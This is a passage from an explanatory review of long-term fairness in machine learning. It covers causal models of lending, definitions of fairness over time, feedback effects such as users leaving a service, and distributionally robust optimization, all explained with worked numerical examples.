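Next, they looked for the pair of cut-offs that maximized profit minus a penalty on the gap in true positive rates, the quantity that equal opportunity sets to zero. The lender has to estimate this gap too. A group's true positive rate is

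(share accepted × repayment rate among borrowers) / share of the whole group that would repay.

For group A under the worked example's original rule, this is 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.62, or 29%. The bank's files contain all of these numbers except the 0.62. To estimate this denominator, Creager and colleagues asked what share of borrowers would repay if the lender accepted people at random, which is another off-policy question. They averaged the answers for ten random policies.

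The rule found with doubly robust estimates performed better in the simulator than the one found with regression. Using separate data mattered because, as *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) warns, the estimate is no longer unbiased if the analyst uses the same records to choose a rule and to evaluate it.

This comparison used only a plain logistic regression. I expect a real bank's gain to depend a lot on how good its regression already was.

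 *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* also notes that the work offers no theoretical analysis of its estimates.

### Applicants whom the old rule always refused

The reweighting in that experiment depended on the random reversals. Under a strict cut-off, Pᵢ is zero for anyone the new rule would newly accept, so the formula would divide by zero. Reweighting needs overlap, meaning that the old rule gave each kind of applicant some chance of the decision the new rule would make. Creager and colleagues therefore require a "mildly stochastic" old policy. They also assume consistency, meaning that a loan under the new rule would turn out as the same loan did under the old one. They describe both assumptions as standard but sometimes hard to verify.

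A lender could deliberately create overlap by reversing some of its decisions. In the worked example with A at 18% of applicants, reversing one decision in ten would cost the bank about 18% of its profit, while reversing only refusals would cost about 8%. The extra loans would also hurt borrowers in group A's lowest band, whose scores fall by an average of 37.5 points per loan.

Standard off-policy evaluation methods fail when the logged decisions were made without any randomness. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) treats this as the extreme case of missing overlap, and uses the natural randomness in users' clicks instead. Refused loan applicants provide no comparable data, so this approach does not carry over to them.

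In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) calculate upper and lower bounds instead of a single estimate. They assume that average outcomes change only gradually with an applicant's features. Suppose 82% of applicants repay at a cut-off of 620, and the rate changes by at most 0.2 percentage points for each point of score. The rate at 560 must then lie between 70% and 94%, so the worked example's bank would make between −0.5 and +0.7 on an average loan. If higher scorers are also never less likely to repay, the upper limit falls to 82%, or a profit of 0.1. If the bank trusts the assumed limit on how fast repayment changes, it would then know that lending at 560 can gain it little and might lose it a fair amount.

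A lender could also evaluate only changes compatible with the old data, such as modest shifts in probabilities that were already above zero. *DOLCE* (2025) describes methods for doing this, but they don't help a lender that wants to evaluate a specific cut-off incompatible with that data.

### A credit bureau that raises low scores

If the analyst knows all the equations, the model becomes a simulator, and the lender need not be the only one whose rule changes. Creager and colleagues add a credit bureau, which turns an applicant's underlying creditworthiness into the score that the bank sees. In their experiment, the bureau raises every score below 600 to 600. (The paper prints this rule as min(X, 600), which would cap high scores instead. The floor it describes is max(X, 600).)

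Without referring to group, the change helps more applicants from the disadvantaged group get loans, but it doesn't make them more likely to repay. Once the bank's cut-off for that group is below 600, everyone in the group qualifies, and the group's average outcome gets worse.

In the table of twenty applicants, the lender accepts five people from group B with a cut-off of 560, and three of them repay. If the bureau raises the other five applicants' scores from 540 to 600, the lender accepts all ten, and seven default. With the usual gains and penalties, the group's mean score then falls by 82.5 points instead of 7.5.

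In the simulation, the bureau's floor on scores affected the bank's profit more under demographic parity than under equal opportunity, because demographic parity led the bank to lend to more people with inflated scores. Creager and colleagues think a real bureau is unlikely to adopt such a floor, since it makes its money from accurate scores. In an earlier version of *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2020), they mention that a computer could learn a bureau policy that improved the disadvantaged group's scores without being given the bank's fairness criterion, but they report no results.

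### Which wrong assumptions matter

Creager and colleagues also ran the lending model for several rounds under equal opportunity to see how much mistaken assumptions matter. In one test, the bank set its cut-offs as if both groups repaid at the same rate at each score. In a more severe test, the simulated borrowers themselves repaid at that pooled rate. Both tests concern the arrow from G to Y, on which Liu and colleagues' analysis and code differ.

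Profit barely changed in either test, but the groups' score changes were much more sensitive, especially in the severe test. In the earlier version's graphs, the errors reach about 1.4% of what a repaid loan earns for profit and about 20 points for average score changes.

A likely reason is that the bank and the borrower break even at different repayment probabilities. In the worked example, the bank breaks even on average when it lends to an applicant who repays with probability 0.8, so a mistake about that applicant costs it nothing. But the applicant gains 30 points on average from the loan. A bank that checks its model only against its profits could therefore badly misjudge how its lending decisions affect a group without noticing.

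These tests changed the numbers in the equations but kept the same graph, so they don't show how much the results would change if an arrow were missing.

### Is race a cause?

The graph has arrows from race to both credit score and repayment, and critics dispute whether race can be a cause in this sense.

Some object that race can't be a cause because nobody can change a person's race in an experiment. Their slogan is "no causation without manipulation". *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) gives the reply associated with Judea Pearl, who developed structural causal models. An intervention can be a purely conceptual change to an equation, which is why we can say that the moon's gravity causes the tides even though we can't move the moon.

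*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) raises a harder objection. Race shapes so much of a person's life that it makes little sense to imagine two people identical except for their race. Treating race as a fixed personal trait also hides the institutions that produce racial inequality, and can lead to the wrong remedy. For instance, if Black borrowers default more often partly because lenders charge them higher interest, the remedy is to change the interest rates, but a graph with only an arrow from race to repayment leaves those rates out.

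Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, argue that racial categories are unstable, unequal statuses that institutions assign to people. For example, the US Census repeatedly added and dropped categories for people of mixed ancestry between 1870 and 1930. They argue that a system that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality, but one that uses racial categories will help entrench those categories. They suggest having software detect segregated groups from data on where people live and whom they know, and applying fairness rules to those groups instead.

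Hanna and colleagues share much of this diagnosis but reject the proposed substitute for existing racial categories. They argue that the existing categories have real power over people's lives and that groups derived from housing patterns may mean little in a court or a school. They also cite evidence that people's recorded race can change after unemployment or prison. This is a problem for a model of feedback in which decisions can change everything about a person except G.

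Creager and colleagues reply that they wanted to demonstrate a method, not to decide whether this model of lending is right. They acknowledge the criticism but keep the arrow from race to credit score because it matches Liu and colleagues' model and the statistics of the data.

This concedes a lot, but the dispute weakens their lending results less than it might seem. A policy intervention changes the equation for T without changing anyone's race. To predict the effect of a new cut-off, the lender needs to know how scores and repayment vary within each group, not what would happen if someone's race changed. The objection is more serious for causal definitions of fairness that imagine such a change. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that these definitions may depend on an outdated view of race as a biological attribute.

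*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) tries to keep race as a cause without that view. It compares race to a color. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, redness causes the pecking, even though every red object is also a specific shade, such as crimson or scarlet. Similarly, the paper treats race as a summary of more specific social and natural features, so changing race in a model means changing some of those features. The analyst has to state which ones, and others can contest the choice on moral or factual grounds.

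Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, questions the idea that measuring an effect of race requires holding everything else equal. To study a prosecutor's charging decisions, a researcher could compare the prosecutor's response to a Black and a white suspect arrested in the same poor neighborhood, or let the place of arrest vary as it typically does between the two groups. Leavitt shows that both comparisons measure well-defined causal effects that can differ. In data from an experiment on political campaigns, Hispanic voters favored a Hispanic candidate when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity, but showed no detectable preference when those traits were the same.

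## What should be equal between groups in the long run?

A causal model can predict how each lending rule would affect each group, but the lender still has to choose which result to aim for. Researchers have proposed many definitions of long-term fairness, and a policy that meets one can badly fail another.

### Four policies over three years

Suppose groups A and B have 100 members each. At the start, 54 members of A and 16 of B are good borrowers, meaning they would repay a loan. The lender can identify good borrowers and lends only to them, but it may refuse some of them. Each year, every two good borrowers with loans help one more member of their group become a good borrower, and half of those refused a loan stop being good borrowers. A group with Q good borrowers and L loans therefore has Q/2 + L good borrowers a year later. These effects are much larger than real ones so that the differences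 show within three years.

| Policy | Good borrowers after three years (A, B) | Total loans (A, B) | Share of good borrowers who got loans (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold both steady | 54, 16 | 81, 24 | 50%, 50% |
| Raise B | 54, 54 | 81, 76 | 50%, 100% |
| Lower A | 16, 16 | 19, 24 | 17%, 50% |
| Raise both | 92, 54 | 133, 76 | 70%, 100% |

The lender can keep the number of good borrowers steady in both groups by accepting half of them in each. It can raise B's number by accepting half of A's good borrowers and all of B's, which takes B from 16 to 24, then 36, then 54. It can lower A's number by accepting a sixth of A's good borrowers and half of B's. It can raise both numbers by accepting all of B's good borrowers and enough of A's that both groups gain the same number each year.

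Either raising B or lowering A achieves equal final qualification. Equal gains can come from holding both groups steady, with a gain of 0 in each, or from raising both by 38.

Whether groups benefit equally over time depends on how we count benefits. Gohar and colleagues describe return parity, which requires the groups' total rewards over time to differ by no more than a set amount. If each loan counts as one unit of reward and the limit is five per 100 members, raising B and lowering A both pass. Xu and colleagues instead propose the long-term benefit rate, which is the total number of good borrowers accepted over the period divided by the total number of good borrowers who applied. Only holding both groups steady equalizes this rate, and it leaves B with less than a third as many good borrowers as A.

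Xu and colleagues divide totals because adding up yearly gaps can mislead. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 good borrowers in the first year and 10 in the second. The lender accepts 80% of A's and 20% of B's in the first year, then reverses the percentages in the second. The gaps of +60 and −60 points cancel out, but A has received 82 loans and B only 28.

### Effects that pass through earlier decisions

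Part of a later gap between groups may come from things the lender doesn't control. In *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, Hu and Zhang (2022) try to isolate the part that passes through the lender's decisions. They use a time-lagged causal graph, which has a separate copy of each applicant's features and decision for every round. Group membership affects the starting features. In each round, group membership and current features affect the decision, and the decision and current features affect the next round's features.

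A path-specific effect is the effect of one variable on another along chosen routes through a causal graph. For long-term fairness, the routes run from group membership through the features and all the earlier decisions to the final decision. Hu and Zhang leave out routes through features that the lender may justifiably use and that its decisions don't change.

Calculating this effect requires both kinds of intervention from the last section. A hard intervention sets the group to A or B along the chosen routes, and a soft intervention applies the lender's rule in every round. The simplest version compares two imagined populations. One starts with A's features and the other with B's, but the lender treats everyone in both as a member of B. The long-term gap is the difference between the two populations' chances of a loan in the final round.

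The short-term gap measures how much the lender's direct use of group membership affects its decisions in a given round. It compares the chance of a loan for people with B's features when the lender treats them as members of A with their chance when it treats them as members of B. The gap can also include the effect of stand-ins for group membership, such as a postcode.

Recall the example in which a loan raises a score by 10 points, a refusal lowers it by 10, and the cut-off is 620. If A starts at 630 and B at 610, A always gets loans and B never does. The short-term gap is zero because the lender ignores the group, but the long-term gap is 100 percentage points. Lowering only B's cut-off to 600 removes the long-term gap and creates a short-term gap in B's favour. A cut-off of 600 for everyone removes both, but the lender must then accept applicants it had considered too risky. (The constraints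 as printed limit only gaps in A's favour, so the separate cut-offs would pass too.)

Hu and Zhang simulated five rounds of lending to 5,000 people and compared their method with models trained as if the population were fixed.

| Model | Long-term gap, round 1 (points) | Long-term gap, round 5 (points) | Largest short-term gap (points) | Accuracy, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 5.8 | 34.0 | 17.4 | 91.7% |
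| Demographic parity | 18.0 | 48.1 | 23.2 | 72.5% |
| Equal opportunity | 8.0 | 35.2 | 2.0 | 81.4% |
| Hu and Zhang's method | 4.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 69.2% |

Their method almost eliminated both gaps but greatly reduced accuracy. In a similar test that began with Taiwanese credit card records, the long-term gap after four rounds was 0.3 points and accuracy was 69%, compared with 43.3 points and 82% without a constraint.

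In both tests, the method had an exact model of how decisions would change people's finances. The simulation also improved each group's finances by a fixed amount every round, whatever the lender decided, and one group's amount was five times the other's. Some of the widening gap therefore probably came from these fixed gains rather than from lending decisions, which makes this a weak test of a definition meant to isolate the effects of those decisions.

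### Equality in what nobody can observe

Two groups can have the same chance of getting a loan while one remains financially much weaker. *Tier Balancing* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore sets a goal for a hidden cause of repayment, called a person's tier, which in lending could be socio-economic status. The tier, H, equals the person's probability of repaying.

A sequence of K decisions achieves tier balancing if, after the last decision, a person's tier H is statistically independent of their group, so that knowing the group doesn't help predict the tier. This is stricter than requiring equal average tiers. If everyone in group A has a tier of 0.5, while half of group B has a tier of 0.9 and half has 0.1, the averages match but the tiers aren't balanced.

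Let D be 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, and let Y be 1 if the person would repay and 0 otherwise. The next tier is

H′ = min{1, H[1 + α_D(2D − 1) + α_Y(2Y − 1)]},

where α_D and α_Y set the strength of the two effects. If both are 0.1, someone who gets a loan and would repay it moves up by 20%, while someone who is refused and wouldn't repay moves down by 20%. Otherwise the tier stays the same.

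Tang and colleagues prove that one round of decisions generally can't balance the tiers. They compare each person with an imagined counterpart who differs only in group membership. Critics who object to treating race as a cause could object to this comparison for the same reason. One round can multiply a tier by only a few fixed factors, so with the numbers above, it could bring counterparts at 0.6 and 0.5 to the same tier, but not counterparts at 0.6 and 0.45. The other exceptions are extreme, such as lending to everyone when one group contains all the good borrowers and no bad ones.

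Perfect prediction widens the gap, under their assumptions about how tiers relate to repayment. Suppose a lender accepts exactly the people who would repay, which satisfies equal opportunity. A person at 0.6 moves to 0.624 on average and a person at 0.4 moves to 0.384, so the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.24. This happens because the person who starts higher is more likely to repay, and so more likely to get the loan that raises them further.

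Tang and colleagues show that a counterfactually fair lender, which makes the same decision about a person and their counterpart, can narrow the gap if repayment itself doesn't affect the tier (α_Y = 0) and loan decisions affect it strongly enough. The required strength falls as the lender refuses more of the people whose repayment would differ from their counterpart's.

If α_D is 0.3, a loan moves counterparts from tiers of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.78 and 0.52, which widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.26. A refusal moves them to 0.42 and 0.28, which narrows it to 0.14. Unless a tier reaches its maximum of 1, the gap narrows only when the lender makes both people worse off. Refusing everyone in every round would bring the groups together by driving all tiers towards zero.

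In a 20-round simulation with the 2003 credit scores, a counterfactually fair lender narrowed the gap between the groups until about round 12, but the gap then widened again. A review after ten rounds would have been misleading, because the gap was still narrowing at that point.

### Equal gains and where they come from

In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang propose qualification gain parity, which requires a policy to produce the same average total gain in qualification in each group. They split any gap in gains between groups into three causal parts.

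Suppose members of A start with high scores and members of B with low ones. Without a loan, people with high scores gain 5 points a year and people with low scores gain nothing. A loan adds 10 points on average and moves someone with a low score into the high range. Over two years, the lender gives A's members a loan each year and B's members a loan only in the first year.

| Source of gain | Group A | Group B | Gap |
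|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the loans | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| Delayed effect of the loans | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Gain without any loans | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| Total | 30 | 15 | +15 |

B's delayed gain comes from spending the second year in the high range. To separate the direct and delayed effects, Lear and Zhang first calculate the gains under a policy that refuses everyone. They then calculate hybrid gains, in which loans move people between score levels but each year's gain is what a refused person at that level would get. Here the hybrid gains are 10 points for A and 5 for B. The delayed effect is the hybrid gain minus the refuse-everyone gain, and the direct effect is the actual gain minus the hybrid gain.

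The direct part connects long-term fairness to a short-term rule called benefit fairness, under which people who would gain equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one. Every loan in the example adds 10 points, so under this rule B's members must also get a second loan. That removes the direct gap and cuts the total gap from 15 points to 5. If A had more people who could gain from a loan, benefit fairness would leave a direct gap, and the short-term and long-term goals would conflict.

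To find a policy, Lear and Zhang train a neural network that gives the probability of approving each applicant. They use proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that improves a policy by trial and error in small steps. Training maximizes

profit − β₁(change from the last policy) − β₂(gap in gains)² − β₃(benefit unfairness),

where the β weights set the importance of each penalty. One version, PPO-C, leaves out the last penalty, and another, PPO-Cb, includes it.

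Lear and Zhang tested PPO-C and PPO-Cb in three versions of D'Amour and colleagues' lending simulation. Two used repayment rates estimated from real loan data, with the disadvantaged group starting lower. In the third, the groups started alike, but the disadvantaged group's scores were more likely to drift downward. In every version, both methods produced smaller gaps in gains than all three comparison methods. PPO-C earned roughly as much as the comparison methods, while PPO-Cb tended to earn less. Training reduced the direct part of the gap more than the delayed part. Lear and Zhang present these comparisons as graphs without stating the sizes of the gaps.

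The results also depend on measuring a gain as the increase in the cube of the score level. A move from level 5 to level 6 then counts 13 times as much as a move from 1 to 2 (216 − 125 = 91, against 8 − 1 = 7). Someone starting at level 1 must climb past level 4 to match a step from 5 to 6. Equal gains on this scale therefore narrow the gap in score levels, whereas equal gains in levels would preserve it.

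Lear and Zhang also extend the criterion to cover the groups' unequal starts. They add an imaginary earlier period in which both groups were alike, so that an initial advantage counts as a gain. In the example with four policies, A's head start of 38 good borrowers would count as a gain for A. Raising only B would then pass, because each group would have gained 38, while raising both would fail, because A would have gained 76 and B 38. In effect, the extended criterion requires the groups' end states to be equal on average.

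### Equal ends, equal gains or the best for the worse-off

Equal gains are hard to defend as the only goal when past discrimination created the starting gap. A policy that changes neither group's position meets this goal, because both gains are zero, but group B stays where it started and the gap remains.

Requiring equal end states has the opposite weakness, because lowering A meets the requirement without helping anyone. In Mouzannar and colleagues' work, under-acceptance also made groups equal by bringing the stronger one down. Jabbari and Wang guard against one kind of decline by ruling out loans that would both lose the lender money and lower the borrower's score on average. But a lender could still lower A by refusing people loans, which harms them.

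A Rawlsian goal is to make the worse-off group as well off as possible. This rules out lowering A but gives no reason to choose between raising B and raising both, since B ends with 54 good borrowers either way. Raising both looks better, because A gains 38 good borrowers without B losing any. But it requires 209 loans instead of 157, which the lender may not be able to afford. A's gain could also hurt B if the groups compete for the same homes or jobs. If they don't compete, requiring equal numbers would limit A's gains without helping anyone.

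*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared goals like these in a simulation of 12,000 men and 12,000 women. In each case the lender pursued profit plus one other goal, using an algorithm that predicts how its policy will change who applies.

| Goal added to profit | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's gain divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
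| A small wealth gap | 4.9 | 47 | 1.05 |
| Wealth of the poorer group | 1.3 | 3,082 | 0.10 |
| Combined wealth of both groups | 4.7 | 1,956 | 0.14 |

Palit and colleagues recommend penalizing the wealth gap, and their lender kept about two thirds of the maximum profit when it did so. This is useful evidence about how much profit a lender would give up, but judging policies by the wealth gap favours the one designed to reduce it. The comparison doesn't show which policy left the poorer group richest. The Rawlsian result also looks like a training failure. Women gained about ten times as much as men and apparently overtook them, at which point a Rawlsian lender should have started helping men. No policy in this simulation could have made the groups equal by making one poorer, because neither a default nor a refusal reduces anyone's wealth.

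### Unequal treatment now for equality later

Raising B means refusing half of A's good borrowers for three years while accepting all of B's. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (Schwöbel and Remmers, 2022) defends this kind of temporary inequality in some cases. Schwöbel and Remmers argue that demographic parity often makes more sense as a long-term aim than as a rule for every decision. In their view, decision makers should first state their ethical goal, then choose how to measure it, and then predict which policy would achieve it.

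The main example is European quotas for company boards, which typically require 30% to 40% women within a few years. People can share the goal of such quotas and still reject the quotas themselves. In a 2010 survey, 77% of Europeans wanted more women in management, but only 19% favoured legal quotas.

The case for preferential treatment is that identical treatment today can preserve inequalities that earlier discrimination created. Women on boards may also serve as role models and encourage others to compete. Schwöbel and Remmers cite Heidari and Kleinberg, who study how to allocate opportunities such as college places when the only aim is to maximize the number of people who get an opportunity and succeed. The best policy gives disadvantaged applicants preference only when later generations count, because successful parents tend to have successful children.

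The case against quotas is that a better-qualified man may lose a place because of an inequality he didn't cause. Colleagues may also assume that women appointed under a quota are less competent, whatever their qualifications. If a company does appoint unqualified women, it may strengthen the stereotype, as in Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium. Schwöbel and Remmers reply that this assumes a shortage of qualified women, although 46% of women in the EU aged 30 to 34 had completed higher education in 2019, compared with 35% of men. This only partly answers the objection, since a degree alone doesn't qualify anyone for a board.

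The harms of preferential treatment also come before the benefits, which depend on people responding as predicted. Schwöbel and Remmers acknowledge that such predictions are difficult. They also argue that preferential treatment should be temporary, and cite the UN convention on discrimination against women, which requires special measures to end once they have achieved equality of opportunity and treatment. If a company needs a quota forever because the pool of candidates never changes, the quota hasn't solved the underlying problem. Raising B can be temporary, because once each group has 54 good borrowers, the lender can accept half of each group and both will stay at that number.

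Researchers disagree about how much inequality to allow in the short term. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* requires a policy to satisfy its fairness constraint in every round, while steering the population towards states in which fairness requires a smaller trade-off. Hu and Zhang set separate limits for the short-term and long-term gaps. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) similarly distinguishes "running fairness", the range tolerated in the short term, from "limit fairness", the range desired in the long term. However, its long-term guarantee assumes that the population doesn't change.

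A strict short-term limit on the difference between the groups' acceptance rates can delay equality for a long time. If the lender may accept 100% of B's good borrowers and 50% of A's, B's number reaches 54 in three years. If the two rates may differ by only 20 percentage points and A's stays at 50%, B's number grows by 20% a year and takes seven years to reach 54. With a limit of 10 points it takes 13 years, and with no difference allowed B never catches up. In this example, the stricter limits don't give A any more loans and only make the lender refuse good borrowers in B whom it could have accepted.

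## What happens when badly served users leave?

In the four-policy example, groups A and B each have 100 members every year, however often the lender refuses them. Real applicants can stop applying, and people can stop using an online service that works badly for them. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues studied what happens when a company keeps retraining a model on data from the users who remain. One of their examples is speech recognition, which makes more mistakes with some accents. Speakers with those accents may stop using it, and then they no longer supply the recordings that would improve it.

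The company in their model doesn't know which group each user belongs to, or even how many groups there are, which is realistic for many online services. It therefore can't apply most of the usual fairness criteria, because they compare rates between known groups.

### How group sizes settle

A group's retention rate, ν, is the probability that a current user is still there in the next round. If the group has λ users now and b new ones arrive each round, its size next round is

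λ′ = νλ + b.

If retention is constant, the group stops growing or shrinking once arrivals exactly replace departures, so that b = (1 − ν)λ. The steady state is therefore

λ = b / (1 − ν).

If 100 users join each group every round, a group with a retention rate of 0.95 settles at 2,000 users and a group with a rate of 0.90 settles at 1,000. The second group ends up half the size because 10% of its users leave each round, compared with 5% in the first. Retention rates of 0.99 and 0.98 also produce a two-to-one ratio, with 10,000 and 5,000 users. These differences develop gradually. If the first two groups both start with 1,000 users, the one with a rate of 0.95 takes about 14 rounds to reach 1,500.

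Hashimoto and colleagues then assume that each group's retention rate falls as its average loss rises, where loss is a numerical measure of the model's errors. Companies usually train a model to minimize the average loss over all current users, so a group of 2,000 counts twice as much as a group of 1,000. Suppose retraining raises the larger group's retention to 0.96 and lowers the smaller group's to 0.88. As the groups move towards 2,500 and 833 users, the smaller group's share falls from a third to a quarter, and it counts for even less when the company next retrains.

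Hashimoto and colleagues use "representation disparity" to mean low average loss but high loss for a small group, and "disparity amplification" to mean the growth of that disparity over time. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) instead uses "representation disparity" to mean unequal group sizes, and studies how fairness constraints affect those sizes.

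### Why a fair start may not last

Amplification can begin even when the groups are the same size and the model works equally well for both. Suppose everyone in one group wants the answer −1 and everyone in the other wants 1, but the service must give everyone the same answer. A user's loss is the squared distance between the answer they get and the one they want. The answer with the lowest average loss is the mean of the answers users want. If the groups are the same size, that mean is 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. If the retention rate is e^(−loss), each group keeps 37% of its users.

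With equal arrivals, this is a fixed point, because nothing changes from one round to the next. But if one group happens to have 51% of the users, the mean moves slightly towards that group, and its retention rises to 38.3% while the other group's falls to 35.3%. In the next round the larger group has 51.1%. Its lead over an even split grows by about a tenth each round at first, so the fixed point is unstable.

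Hashimoto and colleagues give a general condition for this. When k groups have equal sizes and losses, the fixed point is unstable if

ρ > k(1 − ν) / |ν′|.

Here ρ measures how strongly a small shift in the groups' shares affects their losses after the company retrains, and ν′ is the slope of the retention function. In the example, ρ is 4 and the right-hand side is 2(1 − e⁻¹)/e⁻¹, or about 3.4, so any disturbance grows.

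Less loyal users can make the fair point more stable. If the retention rate is e^(−2 × loss), the right-hand side rises to about 6.4 and small disturbances die out. Each group then loses 86% of its users every round, and equal numbers of newcomers to each group restore the balance.

With the original retention function, the larger group's advantage keeps growing:

| Larger group's share | Its loss | Smaller group's loss | Its retention | Smaller group's retention | Average loss |
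|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 37% | 37% | 1 |
| 60% | 0.64 | 1.44 | 53% | 24% | 0.96 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 2.56 | 85% | 8% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.01 | 3.61 | 99% | 3% | 0.19 |

The average loss falls by four fifths while the smaller group's loss more than triples. The average covers only current users, so people who have left no longer raise it, and the model fits those who remain increasingly well. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would mistake this for progress.

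If the loss is the distance instead of its square, the best answer is the median, which jumps to the larger group's preferred answer as soon as one group outnumbers the other. No retention function can make the equal split stable in that case.

Hashimoto and colleagues found the same instability in a simulated classification task with two clusters of users. Each cluster began with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 a round, and its retention rate equalled the model's accuracy for that cluster. One classifier would have worked well for both, and the model started close to it. But the best classifier for one cluster did no better than chance on the other. Random fluctuations gave one cluster slightly more users, retraining favoured that cluster, and after 500 rounds almost none of the data came from the other. In most runs, the model's accuracy for the shrinking cluster didn't start to drop quickly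 until after about 300 rounds, so an early check could have missed the problem.

New users kept arriving in both clusters, so neither could disappear. The steady-state formula gives 2,000 users for a cluster with 50% accuracy and 100,000 for one with 99% accuracy.

### When groups don't have to compete

This instability depends on a conflict between the groups. If a model can serve each group well without hurting the other, ρ is small and a fair start can last. Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Stay or Stray* for a recommender system that has to tell mainstream users from niche ones. In their model, which they also fitted to a music service's logs, users visit more often when the system classifies them correctly and less often when it doesn't. If the two groups' features differ enough, both stay.

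If the features are similar, niche users start to leave once the mainstream group exceeds a certain share of the population. In one simulation that threshold was 35%, and an even split was enough to drive out all the niche users. The threshold can also change as users join and leave. In another simulation, both groups' visits rose at first, then the trend reversed and the niche users left.

Users may also be able to switch to another service. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, model groups that divide their time among several services, each of which retrains on its own users. In the stable outcomes they characterize, each group uses a single service. With two services in the example above, one could end up answering −1 and the other 1, so that nobody has any loss. Leaving then helps people find a service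 that suits them, but only if another company serves their group well.

### Minimizing the worst loss

To protect small groups without identifying them, Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimization, or DRO. The company considers many ways of reweighting its data so that some users count more and others less. It then trains the model to have the lowest possible loss under the worst of these reweightings. In symbols, it chooses the model θ that minimizes

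max E_Q[loss(θ)] over all Q with D(Q, P) ≤ r.

P is the original data, Q is a reweighted version of it, and E_Q is the average loss under Q. D is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (weight − 1)² over the original data. The radius r limits how extreme the reweighting can be.

If a group makes up a share α of users, giving its members a weight of 1/α and everyone else a weight of zero makes the weighted average loss equal to the group's own average loss. As long as r is large enough to allow these weights, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the group's loss. Reducing the worst-case loss therefore lowers the upper limit on the group's loss. The company can do this without knowing who belongs to the group, but it has to decide the smallest group size it wants to protect.

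Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a radius of (1/α − 1)² is large enough for a minority group that makes up a share α of users. This radius is 16 for a group with 20% of users and 81 for a group with 10%, but smaller radii are enough. The divergence is the average squared difference between users' weights and 1. For the 20% group, a fifth of users have a weight of 5 and the rest have a weight of zero, so the divergence is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4. The bound is higher because it uses the largest squared difference, 16, instead of the average. For the 10% group, a radius of 9 is enough.

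The extra room matters because a radius of 16 also allows the worst case to consist entirely of any 6% of users (1/17), and a radius of 81 allows it to consist of any 1.2% (1/82). A company that wants to protect a tenth of its users could therefore end up training mostly for the hardest 1.2%, who may have nothing in common except that the model gets them wrong. The bound can also become useless if the loss only records whether the model is wrong. With a radius of 16, once the model is wrong about 6% of users, the worst case consists entirely of errors, so the bound on every group's error rate is 100%. In practice, companies train on smoother losses, which reduces this problem.

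Protecting a small group can also greatly increase the majority's loss. In the version with plain distances, suppose 90% of users want −1 and 10% want 1. Minimizing average loss gives −1, which leaves the majority with no loss and the minority with a loss of 2, for an average of 0.2. DRO gives an answer close to 0, so everyone's loss is about 1. This halves the minority's loss but makes the average about five times as high. Hashimoto and colleagues accept that their approach inherits the standard criticisms of Rawls, including that it is extremely averse to risk.

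To train the model, the company picks a cut-off, ignores every loss below it and minimizes the squares of the amounts by which the other losses exceed it. With a cut-off of 0.5, a user with a loss of 0.4 has no influence on training, and a small reduction in a loss of 0.9 counts four times as much as the same reduction in a loss of 0.6.

Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that a group's share stays above a chosen minimum if DRO keeps the worst-case loss low enough in every round. Suppose a group supplies 30% of arrivals, the company wants it to remain at least 20% of users, and no group's retention exceeds 95%. The group's retention must then be at least 92.5% (1 − 0.05 × 0.3/0.2). A company can rarely check this, because it doesn't know each group's arrivals or how retention depends on loss. But in the two-cluster simulation, DRO kept the minority's accuracy at about 80%. Even when one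 cluster made up only 1% of the data, the model's accuracy for that cluster was about 75%.

### The autocomplete experiment

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested DRO with people. They built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets that earlier researchers had sorted by estimated demographics into African-American English and what the paper calls Standard-American English. They combined the tweets into five mixtures, in which African-American English made up between 10% and 90% of the tweets. For each mixture, they trained two simple models to suggest the next word, one by minimizing average loss and the other with DRO.

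Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then retyped ten tweets from one of the two dialects with an on-screen keyboard and one system's suggestions. Afterwards they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. Fifty workers tested each combination of system and dialect, for a total of 1,000 workers. Hashimoto and colleagues treated the share who said yes as the retention rate, estimated the rates for other mixtures, and simulated how the two groups of users would change over time.

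In the simulation, DRO raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect, African-American English, from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and retention from 0.70 to 0.85. The change in retention halves the departure rate, from 30% to 15%. If those rates stayed constant, 100 arrivals a round would sustain 667 users instead of 333. Satisfaction and retention fell only slightly for the other dialect.

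Under DRO, satisfaction and retention were higher for the minority dialect than for the majority dialect. The workers' comments suggest they valued help with slang more than help with common words. The predictive loss that the company minimizes is therefore an imperfect guide to who will stay.

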